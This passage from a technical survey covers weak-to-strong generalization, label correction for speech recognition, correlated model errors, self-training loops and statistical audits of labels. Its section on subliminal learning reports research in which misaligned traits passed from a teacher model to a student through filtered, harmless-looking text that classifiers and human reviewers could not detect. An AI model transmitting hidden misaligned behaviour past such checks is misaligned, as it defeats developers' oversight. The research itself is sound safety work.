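*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student model can resist wrong labels. Suppose a wrongly labelled review resembles many correctly labelled ones. A student that treats similar texts alike can't copy the wrong label without also getting the similar reviews wrong, which makes it fit the training data worse.

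In their example, a rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can match every label by relying on those two words, and learn nothing else. A student that starts with a good representation of whole sentences can do better than the rule. Their proof requires enough correct examples near the wrong ones. The Tomlin labels don't meet this requirement, because the recordings most like a Tomlin recording are other Tomlin recordings, which all have the same wrong label.

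For one simple type of student, there is an exact formula. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that fit a linear function by projection, with errors measured as average squares:

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the label error that the student can represent

The student filters out the rest of the label error. It is therefore more accurate than its labels when the part it filters out is larger than the error it would have made with perfect labels. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The formula doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning a large network, but it shows why label accuracy alone can't predict the result.

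Other theories also depend on the student having some advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes earlier explanations in which the student has more capacity, stronger limits on how closely it can fit the labels, or an earlier stopping point. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that the student's error can shrink as fast as the square of the teacher's in one kind of simple network, but also identifies conditions with no improvement.

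A student can also gain knowledge it lacked. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. Before training, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy and their smaller supervisors averaged 79.2%. The students reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels, compared with 86.3% after training on reference labels. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor.

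### Recurring errors in accented speech

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo2Real*, tried to remove systematic errors from a student after training. They used English recordings of speakers with ten African accents and split the accents into two groups of five. One group had human transcripts, and the researchers treated the other as unlabelled. They then swapped the groups. In the main experiment, the source model and the student were the same size of Whisper. The table shows average WER across the ten accents:

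| Training | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106.5% | 54.9% |
| Human labels for the other five accents | 88.2% | 48.6% |
| Pseudo-labels for the target accents | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| Pseudo-labels after a confidence filter | 88.7% | 48.8% |
| Pseudo-labels after a text corrector | 83.8% | 55.6% |
| Pseudo-labels, then a weight adjustment | 57.7% | 45.0% |
| Human labels for the target accents | 62.6% | 41.0% |

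The confidence filter barely helped Tiny and made Small worse. Some of the errors in the labels were ones the source model made repeatedly, such as writing "side" for "said" and adding the words "full stop" to the end of a sentence. The student model then made the same errors on new recordings.

The weight adjustment estimates the effect of such habits from the accents that have human transcripts:

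1. Train one copy of Whisper on the human labels for those accents.
2. Train another copy on pseudo-labels for the same recordings.
3. Subtract the weights of the pseudo-label copy from those of the human-label copy.
4. Train a third copy on pseudo-labels for the target accents, and add a fraction λ of the difference to its weights.

adjusted weights = target weights + λ × (human-label weights − pseudo-label weights)

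The copies in steps 1 and 2 start from the same weights and are trained on the same speech, so the difference between them mostly reflects their labels. Lin and colleagues chose λ using held-out recordings of the accents with human transcripts. In a separate comparison, λ values of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best, and larger values made the student worse.

Tiny's large gain may come mainly from inserting fewer words that weren't spoken. A WER above 100% requires many insertions, and Tiny's WER was above 100% on several accents. On the Twi test recordings, the adjusted model inserted 262 words, while the model trained on human labels for that accent inserted 670. Fewer insertions would also explain how the adjusted model could beat the one trained on human labels.

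Small had fewer errors to remove, and the adjustment didn't suit every accent. It improved eight of them but raised WER on Hausa-accented speech from 58.2% to 78.0%. Without Hausa, the average would have fallen from 46.0% to 41.3%. (Some of the test sets have fewer than 60 recordings, so results for single accents are imprecise.)

The text corrector, a T5 language model trained to turn Whisper's transcripts of the other five accents into human transcripts, was even less consistent. With Whisper Small, it raised WER on Ijaw-accented speech from 52.4% to 137.0% and left the average for the other nine accents almost unchanged. With Whisper Tiny, it lowered WER on six accents and raised it on four. A corrector trained on some accents can therefore make transcripts of another much worse.

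Lin and colleagues also grouped the speakers in the labelled recordings by voice, calculated a separate adjustment for each group and averaged the adjustments. With Whisper Large as the source model and Small as the student, this lowered WER on five accents from 45.4% to 41.9%. Most of the improvement came from Hausa and Swahili, the two accents that the single adjustment had made worse in this setting.

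The method assumes that the source model makes the same kinds of error on both groups of accents. It should also work on errors that a corrector introduces if the copy in step 2 and the target student both train on corrected labels, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

### When models make the same mistakes

Agreement between models is good evidence that an answer is correct only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would mark two models wrong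 when both had given the right answer.

Suppose two models are both right on 85% of questions and both wrong on 5%, and a filter keeps an answer only if they agree. If they give the same wrong answer on 33% of the questions they both get wrong, 1.9% of the kept answers will be wrong. If they do so on 60% of those questions, 3.4% will be wrong.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models. Switching to a better model may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing models.

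More recent tests have also found strong agreement in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model to trust. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

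Speech recognisers may share fewer errors than these models do, but rare names are an exception. If two recognisers both write "savo" for "Tsavo", their agreement makes the error look like a good label.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. A judge that checks a corrector's work can likewise accept errors it would have made itself.

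Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't, in general, show whether training on a supervisor's labels will help or hurt. If two models share an error, comparing their outputs won't reveal it. In one of the paper's examples, the models' outputs are identical in two scenarios, but training on one supervisor's labels helps in one scenario and hurts in the other. Telling the scenarios apart requires some reference labels or reliable knowledge of how the supervisors learned.

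### Dialect, hesitations and style

A corrector tends to replace unusual wording with more common wording. If a speaker says "we was waiting" and the corrector writes "we were waiting", the label has one wrong word. If it does this every time, the student learns to replace the speaker's grammar with standard English. This will barely affect scores on a test set with few speakers of that dialect.

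Few studies have measured this effect directly, but several earlier results suggest it occurs. One corrector changed a correct "what" to "what's", Gemini removed technical terms, and filtering by text probability made student models worse on some Arabic dialects.

A corrector can remove hesitations without affecting the reported results. *ReHear* told its corrector to write the speech exactly as spoken, but also to give only the text "without any explanations or fillers", which a model could read as an instruction to remove "um". *ReHear* also removed common filler words before calculating WER, so the scores can't show whether the corrector had already removed them. Losing hesitations is harmless for searching company earnings calls, but a student model meant to transcribe police interviews or speech therapy may need them.

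When a language model corrects a chatbot's answers, its preferences affect the corrections. Anthropic's harmlessness training used 16 written principles, and the eBay corrector removed what the company considered unnecessary. Written preferences are easier to check. A corrector without written rules may still shorten every answer, soften every opinion or add the same cautious ending, and the student will learn that habit along with the useful corrections.

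One safeguard is to count the features that matter before and after correction. If the original transcripts contain 400 instances of a dialect form and the corrected ones contain 150, someone should listen to the audio for a sample of the changed lines. This comparison won't detect any instances already missing from the original transcripts.

### Traits that pass through filtered text

A student model can pick up some of its teacher model's traits from text that shows no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only outputs that matched a strict number format and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

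The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's reasoning about mathematics problems became misaligned too, giving answers its developers would consider harmful. The researchers had kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless. Neither language-model classifiers nor manual inspection reliably detected the traits in the training data.

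Traits generally passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a *base model*, the model from which both were made. Data from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. Traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think had the same starting point. They proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. The theorem doesn't establish how much of a trait will appear in the student's behaviour.

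*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports the closest experiment to correction. A model prompted to love an animal paraphrased ordinary text without changing its meaning. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

Other experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained open models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system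 prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without one.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from training all the weights in three open models. But LoRA is common because it needs fewer computing resources, and Liu and colleagues used it for both their corrector and their student. A labelling pipeline could therefore meet the conditions for the effect by accident, especially if a model corrects its own answers and then trains on them.

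A corrector with a different base model reduces the risk and may also provide knowledge the student lacks, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes recent evidence that traits can still pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of topics. Light editing is probably safer than full paraphrasing because the corrector writes less of the text, but none of these experiments tested it.

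### Results over several rounds

Liu and colleagues ran five rounds of *ReHear* on one set of earnings calls. In one version, they used the same training settings in every round. In the other, they halved the *learning rate* (the size of each training step) after each round and also made fewer passes through the data. The table shows the student's average WER on test recordings:

| Round | Same settings | Reduced settings |
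|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.98% | 8.98% |
| 1 | 6.48% | 6.30% |
| 2 | 6.35% | 6.43% |
| 3 | 6.51% | 6.42% |
| 4 | 6.75% | 6.48% |
| 5 | 6.77% | 6.53% |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. With the same settings, WER then rose by 0.42 points between the second round and the fifth, well above the standard deviation of about 0.1 points between runs in those two rounds. By the fifth round, the student was no better than a student trained only on the hand-labelled recordings, with a WER of 6.76% for the latter.

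Reducing the settings prevented most of this damage, but later rounds still didn't improve on the WER reached after round one. The cause of the damage is uncertain. Errors may have built up in the labels, or the student may have overfitted the same 11 hours of hand-labelled speech, since each round continued from the previous student's weights. Reducing the amount of training would help with both problems.

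Two earlier Mandarin pipelines, *LESS* and LLM-Filter, were still improving slightly when they stopped after three rounds. Developers therefore have to test on their own data to find how many rounds are useful.

### Confirmation bias

Errors can build up through *confirmation bias*, in which a model trains on its own mistakes, becomes more confident in them and repeats them in the next round. A confidence filter can make this worse. Suppose a recogniser gives "Tomlinson" a probability of 60% for a caller named Tomlin, and the filter discards the line in the first round because it requires 80%. If the student learns "Tomlinson" from other lines and raises its probability to 85%, the wrong label passes in the next round.

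Liu and colleagues blame confirmation bias for the poor results of raw pseudo-labels on earnings calls and meetings. They don't report results for each round of that training, so bad labels in the first round may also have caused the damage.

### When a corrector keeps the loop stable

A good corrector can prevent errors from growing without limit. Let e be the share of labels that the source model gets wrong, with f and b again the fix and break rates. If the student makes mistakes at the same rate as its corrected labels, the error rate in the next round is

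next e = b + (1 − f − b) × e

Over many rounds, the error rate approaches b / (f + b), whatever it was at the start. With a fix rate f of 40% and a break rate b of 5%, this is 11%, which is also the break-even point for a single correction. A source model that starts with a 40% error rate improves to 27%, then 20%, then 16%. One that starts at 5% gets worse, rising to 7.8%, then 9.3%, then 10.1%.

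Students don't always match the error rate of their labels. Let m be the student's error rate with perfect labels, and r the number of extra errors it makes for each extra error in the labels. Then

next e = m + r × (b + (1 − f − b) × e)

The errors settle at a fixed level if r × (1 − f − b) is less than 1. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues on banking calls, r averaged 1.31, so errors would grow each round without a corrector. A corrector that broke no correct labels would need a fix rate of at least 24% to stop the growth. This estimate is rough because it treats word errors as whole wrong labels and assumes that r stays constant.

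A similar argument applies to a *verifier*, a filter that accepts or rejects labels without changing them. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 labels, it keeps 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones, an error rate of 7.7%. If the student matches that rate on new data and the verifier works equally well again, the next set of accepted labels has an error rate of 2.7%. In this idealised case, any verifier that accepts right labels more often than wrong ones lowers the error rate every round.

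These calculations depend on several assumptions:

- The fix, break and acceptance rates stay the same, although the fix rate may fall as the source model improves.
- The corrector or verifier knows something that the student doesn't, for example from the recording or a set of program tests. If its knowledge comes from the same model, it is likely to share the student's errors.
- Each error has the same chance of being caught. Errors of a kind that the verifier always accepts will return in every round.
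- Filtering doesn't change the mix of examples, as it would if the verifier rejected most labels for one accent.

Applying the formula to each group separately can reveal problems that don't show in the average. If the corrector fixes 10% of wrong labels for one group of speakers and breaks 15% of right ones each round, the error rate for that group will approach 60%. The error rate for the name "Tomlin", which the corrector always changes, reaches 100% after one round.

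### Model collapse

Repeatedly training a model on its own output, or on that of earlier models, can also cause *model collapse*, in which the model gradually loses rare content and produces less varied text. This can happen even if no single label is clearly wrong.

Suppose a model writes fictional customer-service chats, and one surname appears in 1 of every 1,000 chats. A new model trains on 2,000 of them, reproduces the frequencies it sees, and writes the next 2,000. The surname has a 14% chance of being missing from the first set, in which case no later model will learn it. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 71%, even though each model copied its training data faithfully.

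Speech pipelines have some protection because the recordings still contain the surname, so a good corrector can restore it. When a model writes both the questions and the answers, there is no recording to restore it from. In both cases, a corrector that favours common words speeds up the loss of rare ones. Keeping the original data in every training set helps, and *ReHear*, *LESS* and LLM-Filter all included their hand-labelled recordings in every round.

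### When to stop

The same held-out recordings or questions, with reference labels, should serve as a test after every round. These results are reasons to stop and return to the best earlier student:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The student's error rate has stopped falling by more than the difference between repeated runs | Another round is unlikely to help |
| The corrector changes fewer labels, but people find as many errors as before | The models have come to share the same mistakes |
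| Rare names, dialect forms or hesitations become less common in labels for the same recordings | The labels are losing variety |
| The average improves, but one group gets worse | The corrector is harming that group |
| New transcripts contain repeated phrases that nobody said | The student has learned a habit from its labels |
| The student agrees with new labels more often than those labels are right | The student is copying errors |

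Burns and colleagues compared a student's answers with new labels to detect whether it was imitating label errors. The new labels must come from the same source model and corrector but cover examples outside the training set. If 90% of them are right, a student that makes no errors would agree with 90%. A student that agrees with 96% must be reproducing at least six of every ten wrong labels, and another round of training would start from those errors.

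## Checking the labels and the trained model against human judgement

People can check only a small part of a large training set, but even 200 checks can show roughly how many labels are wrong and which step of the pipeline lets the errors through, if they pick the examples at random within groups.

### An audit with 200 checks

Suppose a pipeline has corrected 100,000 lines of speech. Its filter compares each corrected line with a second recogniser's transcript and discards 15,000 of them. The auditors draw 50 lines at random from each of four groups, listen to the recordings and mark each line as right or wrong:

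| Group | Lines | Wrong, out of 50 | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60,000 | 2 | 4% | 0.5% to 14% |
| Lightly edited | 20,000 | 6 | 12% | 5% to 24% |
| Heavily edited | 5,000 | 20 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| Discarded | 15,000 | 30 | 60% | 45% to 74% |

The first three groups form the training set of 85,000 lines. To estimate its error rate, weight each group by its share of those lines:

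(60/85) × 4% + (20/85) × 12% + (5/85) × 40% = 8.0%

Pooling the 150 checks without weights would give 28 / 150, or 19%. That is far too high, because heavily edited lines make up a third of the checks but only 6% of the training set. The margin of error for the weighted figure is

1.96 × √(sum over groups of share² × p(1 − p) / n)

where p is a group's error rate and n its number of checks. Here it comes to 4.5 points either way.

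The unchanged lines have the lowest error rate, but they probably contain about 2,400 errors that the corrector missed, more than the heavily edited lines contain. About 40% of the discarded lines were correct, so the filter removed roughly 6,000 good labels. If the auditors also mark the original version of each edited line, they can see which edits improved the line and which made it worse.

The table gives exact confidence intervals, which Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend over the usual textbook formula in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. That formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If all 50 lines in a group were right, it would give an error rate of 0% with no uncertainty, while the exact interval would run from 0% to 7%.

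Klie and colleagues also calculated how precisely a single random sample measures the error rate. In a batch of 1,000 labels, checking 200 measures an error rate of 5% to within 2.75 percentage points and one of 10% to within 3.75 points. The intervals are slightly wider for a dataset of 100,000. Finding 10 wrong labels in 200 gives a range of 2.4% to 9.0%, and finding 20 gives 6.2% to 15.0%.

People can check fewer labels if they only need to know whether a batch is good enough. In *acceptance sampling*, a method from manufacturing, they check labels one at a time until the errors are clearly few enough to accept the batch or numerous enough to reject it. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, treating an error rate of 2% as acceptable and 5% as unacceptable. Deciding took about 98 checks on average, while measuring the error rate to within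 2 percentage points took 288 to 443, depending on the rate assumed in advance.

A random audit will usually miss rare systematic errors. An error that affects 1 line in 1,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 200 lines. Auditors can search for these errors separately, for example by listing every technical term that the corrector changed. Lines found this way shouldn't count towards the error rate, because they are not a random sample.

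### Dividing the checks between groups

The most precise estimate comes from giving more checks to large groups and to groups with mixed results. The standard rule, called *Neyman allocation*, makes a group's number of checks proportional to

share × √(p(1 − p))

For the four groups in the example, this means 84, 46, 18 and 52 checks. The margin of error for all 100,000 lines would be 3.9 points, compared with 4.2 for checks proportional to group size, 4.3 for 50 in each group, and 5.1 for 200 lines drawn without groups. Equal numbers therefore widen the margin only slightly here, and they provide much more information about the heavily edited lines, which would get only 10 checks under proportional allocation.

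The savings in human labelling vary. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), which compares systems that detect a spoken keyword, groups recordings by whether two models agree on them and estimates that this reduces the number of human labels needed by about 24%. In the simulations of *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), the best way of grouping items and allocating labels among the groups saved up to half of the work, and the worst saved nothing.

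Neyman allocation requires error rates that are unknown before the audit, and estimating them from a model's confidence is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had already checked. Using automatic scores to set the allocation made the estimate more accurate for 13 systems, but its mean squared error ranged from 50% lower to 72% higher than with proportional allocation. In the worst case, the scorer rated every answer in its top group as almost certainly right, so the number of answers checked in that group fell from 25 to 5, although only 77% of the group's answers were right. A pipeline that checks few of its unchanged lines because they are assumed to be correct could miss errors in the same way.

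A small pilot can supply better guesses. Using one improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 systems, but pooling the pilot labels with the later ones made the intervals too narrow, so nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Proportional allocation is a safe default for estimating an overall rate, with a minimum number of checks for any group whose own rate matters.

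### Adding machine labels to the human ones

A machine can label every example, and people can measure how far off those labels are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. For an average, their estimate is

machine average on all examples − average of (machine label − human label) on the checked examples

Suppose a judge model marks 12% of the 100,000 lines as wrong. People check 200 random lines from the set and find 30 wrong, or 15%. The judge had marked 18 of those 30 as wrong, along with 4 correct lines, for a total of 22, or 11%. The judge's rate on the checked lines is therefore 4 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 12 + 4 = 16%.

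The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / checked examples + variance of the machine labels / all examples)

This gives a margin of 3.9 points, compared with 4.9 for the human checks alone. Without the judge, people would have to check about 325 lines to get the same precision. But if the judge had raised 20 false alarms and missed 20 errors, the margin would be 6.2 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by using the data to choose a weight that reduces the influence of poor machine labels.

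*Design-based supervised learning* lets the chance of a human check differ between examples, so it suits an audit with unequal groups. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, first train a model to predict the human label from the machine label and other information. They then calculate a value for each example:

corrected value = prediction + (checked / chance of being checked) × (human label − prediction)

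Here "checked" is 1 if a person labelled the example and 0 otherwise. The chance must be known and above zero for every example.

Suppose each line in a group has a 1 in 50 chance of being checked, and the model predicts a 10% chance of error for each one. An unchecked line gets the value 0.1. A checked line gets 0.1 + 50 × (1 − 0.1) = 45.1 if it is wrong and 0.1 + 50 × (0 − 0.1) = −4.9 if it is right. If 15% of the lines are wrong, these values average 0.15, even though the model's prediction was too low.

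Labels of 45.1 or −4.9 are unusable for training. Both methods correct a measured quantity, such as the share of wrong labels or the difference in error rate between two accents. Neither identifies which unchecked lines are wrong, so the training set still contains the same errors. Egami and colleagues say their method isn't suited to tasks that need a label for each document.

Even accurate machine labels need this kind of correction when people draw conclusions from them. In one simulation, the labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. The labelling errors were related to the variables in the regression, so more data didn't cancel them out.

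*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on regressions in four datasets. On average, both did better than expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning was usually the more accurate of the two, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than expert labels alone. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Egami and colleagues got good results with 100, but they were estimating simple proportions, which require less data than a regression with several coefficients.

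These methods add little to a well-grouped audit when estimating a simple error rate. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that a linear correction reduced the mean squared error by 6% to 38% on preference data when the checks weren't grouped by score. With ten groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced it by only 1% to 5% across all their main tests.

### When the human labels are wrong too

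These corrections treat the human label as the truth. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated audits in which two people labelled each item and tended to make mistakes on the same difficult ones. With their majority label as the reference, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 43% and 82% of the time for a simple proportion, and never for a regression coefficient.

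Their remedy is to have an expert review a random sample of the audited items, including some on which the two people agreed. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss the errors that both people made. They use the expert's decisions to correct the human labels, then use the corrected human labels to correct the machine labels. This restored coverage to about 95%. When the ordinary human labels were reasonably informative, it also reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels. In the settings they studied, auditing 10% to 20% of the items and sending 10% to 25% of those to an expert worked well.

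### People who review machine suggestions

Showing people the corrected label and asking whether it is right seems quicker than asking them to label from scratch. In a survey reported in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), annotators estimated that a language model's labels and explanations cut their working time by at least half.

A controlled experiment found no such saving. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people assign themes to quotes from community conversations. On the main dataset, people without suggestions took an average of 54 seconds per quote, and people with suggestions took between 66 and 91. The people with suggestions also answered an extra question about the suggestions' quality, which may explain part of the difference. They generally felt more confident in their work.

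The suggestions also changed the labels. The majority label from five people included 40% of the themes GPT-4 had chosen when they worked without its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. Unassisted people found one theme, basing decisions on data, in 4 of the 200 quotes, while people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. The themes were open to interpretation, so suggestions may have less influence on people correcting a transcript, who can listen to the recording.

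People can miss errors in objective tasks too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors in figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions, then asked 2,784 people to check them. People caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that broke one of the task's written rules. Models that correct transcripts also tend to leave plausible errors in place.

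Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong suggestions than the other half but rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%). An audit meant to find errors could therefore ask for a verdict first and collect the corrected text in a separate step. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, and a bonus for the best performers made no clear difference. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how accurate people would have been without them.

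The speech study closest to this kind of work, *An Exploratory Framework for LLM-assisted Human Annotation of Speech Datasets* (Johnson, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), did not use a human reviewer. From each Whisper transcript of an earnings call, GPT-4o picked the ten sentences with the most names likely to be misspelled. It then received correct versions of these sentences and used them to correct the rest of the transcript. If it changed more than 25% of the words in a ten-sentence passage, the system kept Whisper's text.

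The score for names, which combines how many were found and how many were right, rose from 87.5% to 92.4%, while WER fell only slightly, from 11.05% to 10.92%. When GPT-4o corrected the transcripts without correct sentences as examples, WER rose to 11.80%. Five correct sentences per call worked as well as twenty, so a small amount of well-targeted human input can noticeably improve names. But the correct sentences came from the dataset's existing reference transcripts, and nobody timed a reviewer or tested whether Whisper's text would have influenced one.

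To measure that influence, auditors should give some items to people who work blind, seeing only the recording or the question. Suppose reviewers who can see the corrected labels accept 46 of 50, but blind transcriptions of the same recordings match only 41 of the labels. A third person can then listen to the disputed lines without knowing which version came from the model. If the labels turn out to be wrong, the reviewers were too trusting, and the audit's estimate of the error rate is too low.

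Planting known errors among the items also helps estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors (80%) and find 8% of the real labels wrong, the true error rate is probably nearer 10%. This assumes that they rarely mark correct labels as wrong and that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Was correction worth it?

Better labels are useful only if they produce a better student. The most informative test takes the four students that separate selection from correction and adds one trained on human labels, all drawing on the same pool of recordings or questions. In this invented example, each WER is an average over five training runs, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 points:

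| Training labels | Student WER |
|---|---|
| Original | 14.0% |
| Original, filtered | 13.1% |
| Corrected | 13.4% |
| Corrected and filtered | 12.7% |
| Human | 11.5% |

Correction and filtering together closed 1.3 points of the 2.5-point gap between the original and human labels. Filtering alone closed 0.9, so the corrector added 0.4. A reader who compared only the first and fourth rows would wrongly attribute all 1.3 points to the corrector.

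With five runs each, the margin of error for a difference between two students is about 0.3 points, so the corrector's 0.4-point difference is probably real. The same result would be inconclusive with one run each, because the margin would be about 0.55 points. Repeated runs don't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test recordings. One way to estimate it is to recalculate the difference on many random resamples of the test speakers.

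The students should start from the same weights, receive the same amount of tuning and, as when choosing a threshold, train for the same number of steps. There are two fair ways to build the second row. Using the examples that passed the filter after correction isolates the effect of the new wording. Using the best filter available without a corrector shows whether the pipeline needs a corrector.

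The pipeline is meant to avoid having people label the whole pool, so the comparison can use a smaller pool that people have already transcribed. A useful second comparison is a student trained on as many human labels as could be bought for the cost of running the corrector. If that student performs better than the one trained on corrected transcripts, the money is better spent on human labels.

Results from Prakash and colleagues show why small differences should be confirmed by repeating the experiment. Their student trained on the audio corrector's labels beat the one trained on human labels on the easier audiobook test set, but the two were nearly level on the harder set, at 8.34% and 8.32%. They report only one figure for each student, so the advantage on the easier set could be due to chance.

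### Keeping the corrector away from the test set

If the same model corrects the training and test labels, the test counts errors that a student copied from the corrector as correct. Suppose a test contains 1,000 names, and the corrector always gets the same 50 wrong. A student trained on corrected labels makes those 50 errors and 40 others, while a student trained on human labels makes 60 errors, none of them on those 50 names. Scored against the corrected labels, the first student has 40 errors and the second has 110, although the true counts are 90 and 60.

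| Student trained on | Error rate on human test labels | Error rate on corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected labels | 9% | 4% |
| Human labels | 6% | 11% |

The worse student scores higher on the corrected test set. Human review may not fix this if the reviewers start from the corrector's text. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 answers against two sets of human labels. The average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels) was 0.47 against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

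People should therefore write the test labels without seeing any output from the source model, the corrector or the student. Scoring also needs care, because a language model that tidies up transcripts before the WER calculation might replace a rare name in both the human transcript and the one being scored, which would hide an error.

Evaluators also need to break the results down by group. Suppose 90% of the test speech comes from a common accent, and correction lowers the student's WER on it from 10% to 8%. On the other 10%, WER rises from 20% to 30%, but the average still improves from 11.0% to 10.2%. The evaluators should choose the groups before they see the results. With 20 groups and 95% intervals, about one will show a difference by chance, so a surprising result in a small group is a reason to collect more test data from it.

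### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Label WER improves, but the student gets worse | The corrector replaced scattered errors with consistent ones, or the filter removed the difficult examples | Repeated errors in the labels, and the mix of examples before and after filtering |
| The student improves on corrected test labels but not on human ones | The student and the test labels share the corrector's errors | Blind transcriptions of the lines where the two sets of labels differ |
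| Filtered original labels work as well as filtered corrected ones | The benefit comes from choosing easier or cleaner examples | Whether a filter that needs no corrector does just as well |
| The student trained on corrected labels beats the one trained on human labels | More consistent formatting, a corrector that learned from extra human labels, or chance | Formatting rules, the corrector's training data and repeated runs |
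| The average improves, but names or technical terms get worse | The corrector prefers common words | Every term that became less frequent after correction |
| The student leaves words out | The corrector deletes hesitations, repetitions or passages it can't interpret | Length of the labels before and after correction |
| Reviewers who see the labels find fewer errors than blind ones | The labels influence the reviewers | Planted errors and a larger blind sample |
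| The audit finds few errors, but the student keeps making the same mistake | The error is too rare for a random audit to find | A search of the training labels for that mistake |
| The best set of labels changes from run to run | The differences are smaller than the variation in training | More runs and a larger test set |
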